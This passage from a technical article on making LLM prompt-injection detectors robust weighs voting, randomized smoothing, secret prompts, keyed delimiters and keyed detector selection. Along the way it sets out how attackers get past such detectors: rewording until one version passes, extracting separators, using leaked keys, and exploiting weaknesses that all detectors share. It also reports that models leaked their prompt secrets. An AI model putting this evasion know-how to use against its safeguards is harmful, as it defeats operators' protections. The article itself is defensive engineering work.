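Blocking an input if any of five runs flags it makes the detector stricter. If each run misses an attack 40% of the time, this rule stops 99% of attempts, since all five runs have to miss it (0.4^5 is about 1%). But a harmless input with a 5% chance of being blocked in one run has a 23% chance of being blocked across five (1 − 0.95^5). The false alarm rate rises less if false alarms come from a few harmless texts that the detector blocks every time, because repeated runs don't change the verdict on those.

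This rule works much like a lower threshold. An input with P(unsafe) of about 0.13 has an even chance of passing all five runs. If the interface returns probabilities, blocking everything above 0.13 is about as strict, but takes only one run and avoids the noise. In general, blocking an input when at least k of n runs label it unsafe approaches a threshold of k/n as n grows.

Voting among different detectors can help more, because they may make different mistakes. But the table assumes that these mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. If one wording exploits a weakness that all five detectors share, all five will allow it, and the four extra runs will have added cost without protection.

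### Votes over altered copies

A detector can judge slightly altered copies of a text instead of judging the same text repeatedly. Randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers, adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. For text, the operator could leave out a different tenth of the words in each copy.

Suppose a hostile text has a margin of −2 only because of one carefully chosen phrase. A greedy detector allows the text in all ten runs, so an ordinary vote allows it too. If the detector instead reads ten copies with words removed, and the phrase loses a word in seven of them, those seven may have positive margins, which makes the vote seven to three for a block. Voting on altered copies can't help when the detector fails to recognise a request as harmful in any wording. Removing words can also delete the harmful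 part or make a harmless message look strange.

Voting over noisy copies of an input can work even if the noise is the same on every request. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compared randomized smoothing with a version that used fixed noise. The two versions' accuracies under attack converged once each vote included about five copies, far fewer than the usual 100. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining verdicts on nearby inputs, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. When attackers could resubmit an image, the random version became less robust than the fixed one, even with 100 copies.

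Lucas and colleagues conclude more broadly that making a defence deterministic doesn't reduce its robustness, but one of their own results is less favourable. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a second model to clean it, was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise but only 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the random version. Fixing a single pattern can therefore reduce robustness considerably, while a few patterns may be enough to preserve it. A system that alternates between patterns isn't repeatable, but an operator could make it so by applying all three to every input and taking a vote.

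Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove that an operator can fix the draws in advance and keep most of the protection. The operator makes t random draws once, keeps them, and uses the majority verdict across all of them for every input. A sufficient number of draws is

t = (100 / η²) × ln(N / δ)

N is the number of altered versions of an input that the attacker can choose from, and δ is the accepted risk that the draws turn out badly. The proof covers inputs for which the random detector's error rate is below ½ − η on every altered version. With η = 0.1, the random detector must be right more than 60% of the time on each version.

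Fixed draws can work because a majority of many draws will very probably be right about any one version. If the number of draws, t, is large enough, the total chance of failure stays small even when the attacker can pick from N versions. t grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a million possible versions require about 184,000 draws, and a trillion require about 322,000. Nobody would run a language model that many times on each input, so the formula doesn't give a practical number of draws.

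An earlier defence drew fresh random filters for an image network each time it classified a picture. Ahmadi and colleagues instead trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed filters, and used the majority vote. On CIFAR-10, this did slightly better under all three attacks than the earlier method did with 30 fresh draws.

| Attack | 11 fixed draws | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.8% |
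| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| FGSM | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The differences are small and may come from training 11 separate networks. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is usually the strongest of the three, did the least damage, so the attacks may not have been at full strength. Still, these results give little reason to prefer fresh randomness if the operator can run a fixed panel. For an LLM detector, the panel could consist of several system prompts, or several fixed ways of altering the text, each with greedy decoding. The verdict would then be repeatable as long as the scores are repeatable.

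### Hidden prompts and random delimiters

A fixed panel can still be unpredictable to an attacker who doesn't know what is in it. The simplest secret is the system prompt. An attacker who downloads the same open-weight model but doesn't have the prompt can only test attacks on an approximate copy.

Operators shouldn't rely on a model to keep the secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker that learned from the responses. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret in their prompts, the first two within ten rounds. A detector that returns only "block" or "allow" gives an attacker much less information than these chat models did, but one that sends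 its reasoning to the user could reveal its prompt similarly.

Random delimiters, which stop an attacker from imitating the boundary around untrusted text, are a narrower kind of secret. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a system that picks a separator at random from a list for each request. A correct guess lets the attacker around the protection, and a wrong guess still works occasionally. If the list has n separators and a wrong guess works with probability q, an attacker who knows the list succeeds with probability

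1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

With 100 separators and q = 2%, each attempt has about a 3% chance of success. Using 1,000 separators lowers this only to 2.1%, because most successes no longer depend on guessing the separator. At 3%, 100 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

A model's response can also reveal a secret. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts a separator from one response and uses it in a later request. Its system generates a new separator for each request from a nonce, a random value used only once, so the extracted separator is no longer in use. For live systems, the paper recommends a keyed hash with a secret that belongs to the application.

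Computing the delimiter from the input with a secret key keeps verdicts repeatable and also protects against leaks. An attacker who learns the delimiter for one text has to insert it into that text to use it, which changes the text and therefore the delimiter.

How much a random setting's protection depends on secrecy varies with the data format. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), random values in the field names of an agent's data kept the success rate of attacks on web pages at 0% when the attacker guessed the values wrongly, but the rate was 60% to 100% when the guess was correct. For data stored as simple name-value pairs, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time even with a correct guess.

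Some delimiters may not need to be secret. *LTBD* (2026) trains a model to recognise special boundary markers by their internal representation, which ordinary typed text doesn't acquire. An attacker who knew the markers and imitated them raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.00% to only 0.48%. The training data included the same kinds of imitation, so the result is weaker evidence of resistance to new kinds.

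Delimiters, secret or not, only protect the boundary. They don't stop a text from being worded so that the detector considers it harmless.

### Choosing the detector with a key

A secret key can also decide which detector judges an input. The operator gets a choice that looks random from outside but that the operator can reproduce:

1. Keep a secret key on the server.
2. Compute a keyed hash of the input.
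3. Use the result to pick one detector from the list.
4. Record the key's version and the chosen detector with the verdict.

In the two-detector game, an attacker who sends wording a still has a 50% chance of reaching detector A. Resending identical text doesn't help, because the hash selects the same detector. An investigator with the key can reproduce the verdict later.

The weakness is that any edit produces a new hash. If wording a still passes A after small changes in punctuation, five slightly different copies again have a 97% chance of including a success. Ignoring punctuation, spacing and capitalization when hashing stops the most trivial edits from producing a new hash, but paraphrases still produce one.

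Choosing the detector by account instead of by text would give each user a single detector. Rewording a message wouldn't change which detector checked it, but an attacker could keep testing messages until one passed, or open another account. Two people who sent the same message might also get different verdicts, which would be hard to justify in an appeal.

If the key leaks, an attacker can calculate in advance which detector will judge each wording and send only those that reach the detector they know how to pass. Ten detectors then offer no more protection than the weakest one. Replacing the key is much faster than training a new detector, but it changes some verdicts, and the operator has to keep the old key to reproduce earlier verdicts.

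An attacker with unlimited attempts doesn't need the key and can try new wordings until one passes. A keyed choice then has a disadvantage compared with fresh random draws, because the successful wording keeps working until the operator changes the key or the detector. Limiting attempts makes the secret more useful, and changing the key regularly limits how long a successful wording works.

### Settings for three uses

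For most operators, a deterministic combination of different detectors is a better starting point than a higher temperature. Resubmitting the same input gives an attacker the same result, and according to the theory, temperature noise has no advantage over a well-chosen threshold. If running every detector would be too slow or expensive, operators could consider using a secret key to choose which ones to run. How strict the system should be depends on who can attack it and how much harm a miss would cause.

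Users of a public chatbot can see when it refuses and can try again, so it matters to store verdicts and limit attempts. An agent that reads untrusted documents may take a harmful action if the classifier misses a single attack, which justifies a stricter rule and more human review. In research, other people need to reproduce the judge's results, so keeping its settings secret does more harm than good. The judge should also be separate from any detector under test, or the two may miss the same cases.

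Each system also needs limits that still apply when the detector is wrong. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked responses before delivery. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code works well for secrets a program can recognise, but it can't identify every harmful answer. For an agent, restricting permissions is more reliable, because even a persuasive injection can't make a model send money if it has no permission to do so.

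| Setting | Public chatbot | Agent reading untrusted documents | Judge in research evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Greedy decoding or a tested probability threshold | Hold the document if any of two or three different detectors blocks it | Probabilities or greedy decoding, or a majority vote if neither is available |
| Randomness | None in the verdict; a keyed choice of detector if running all of them costs too much | None in the verdict; delimiters computed with a key | Repeated fresh runs to measure the flip rate |
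| Secrecy | Hide scores and the system prompt, but plan for leaks | Hide the prompt and key; replace the key after a leak | Publish the prompt, model version, threshold and voting rule |
| Repeated inputs | Reuse the stored verdict and limit attempts | Reuse the stored verdict for an identical document and context | Switch off stored verdicts when measuring repeatability |
| Limits if the detector misses | No access to secrets or other users' data; code checks answers before delivery | Read-only access by default; a person approves payments, outgoing messages and deletions | The tested model runs in isolation, without real accounts; people check a sample of the labels |
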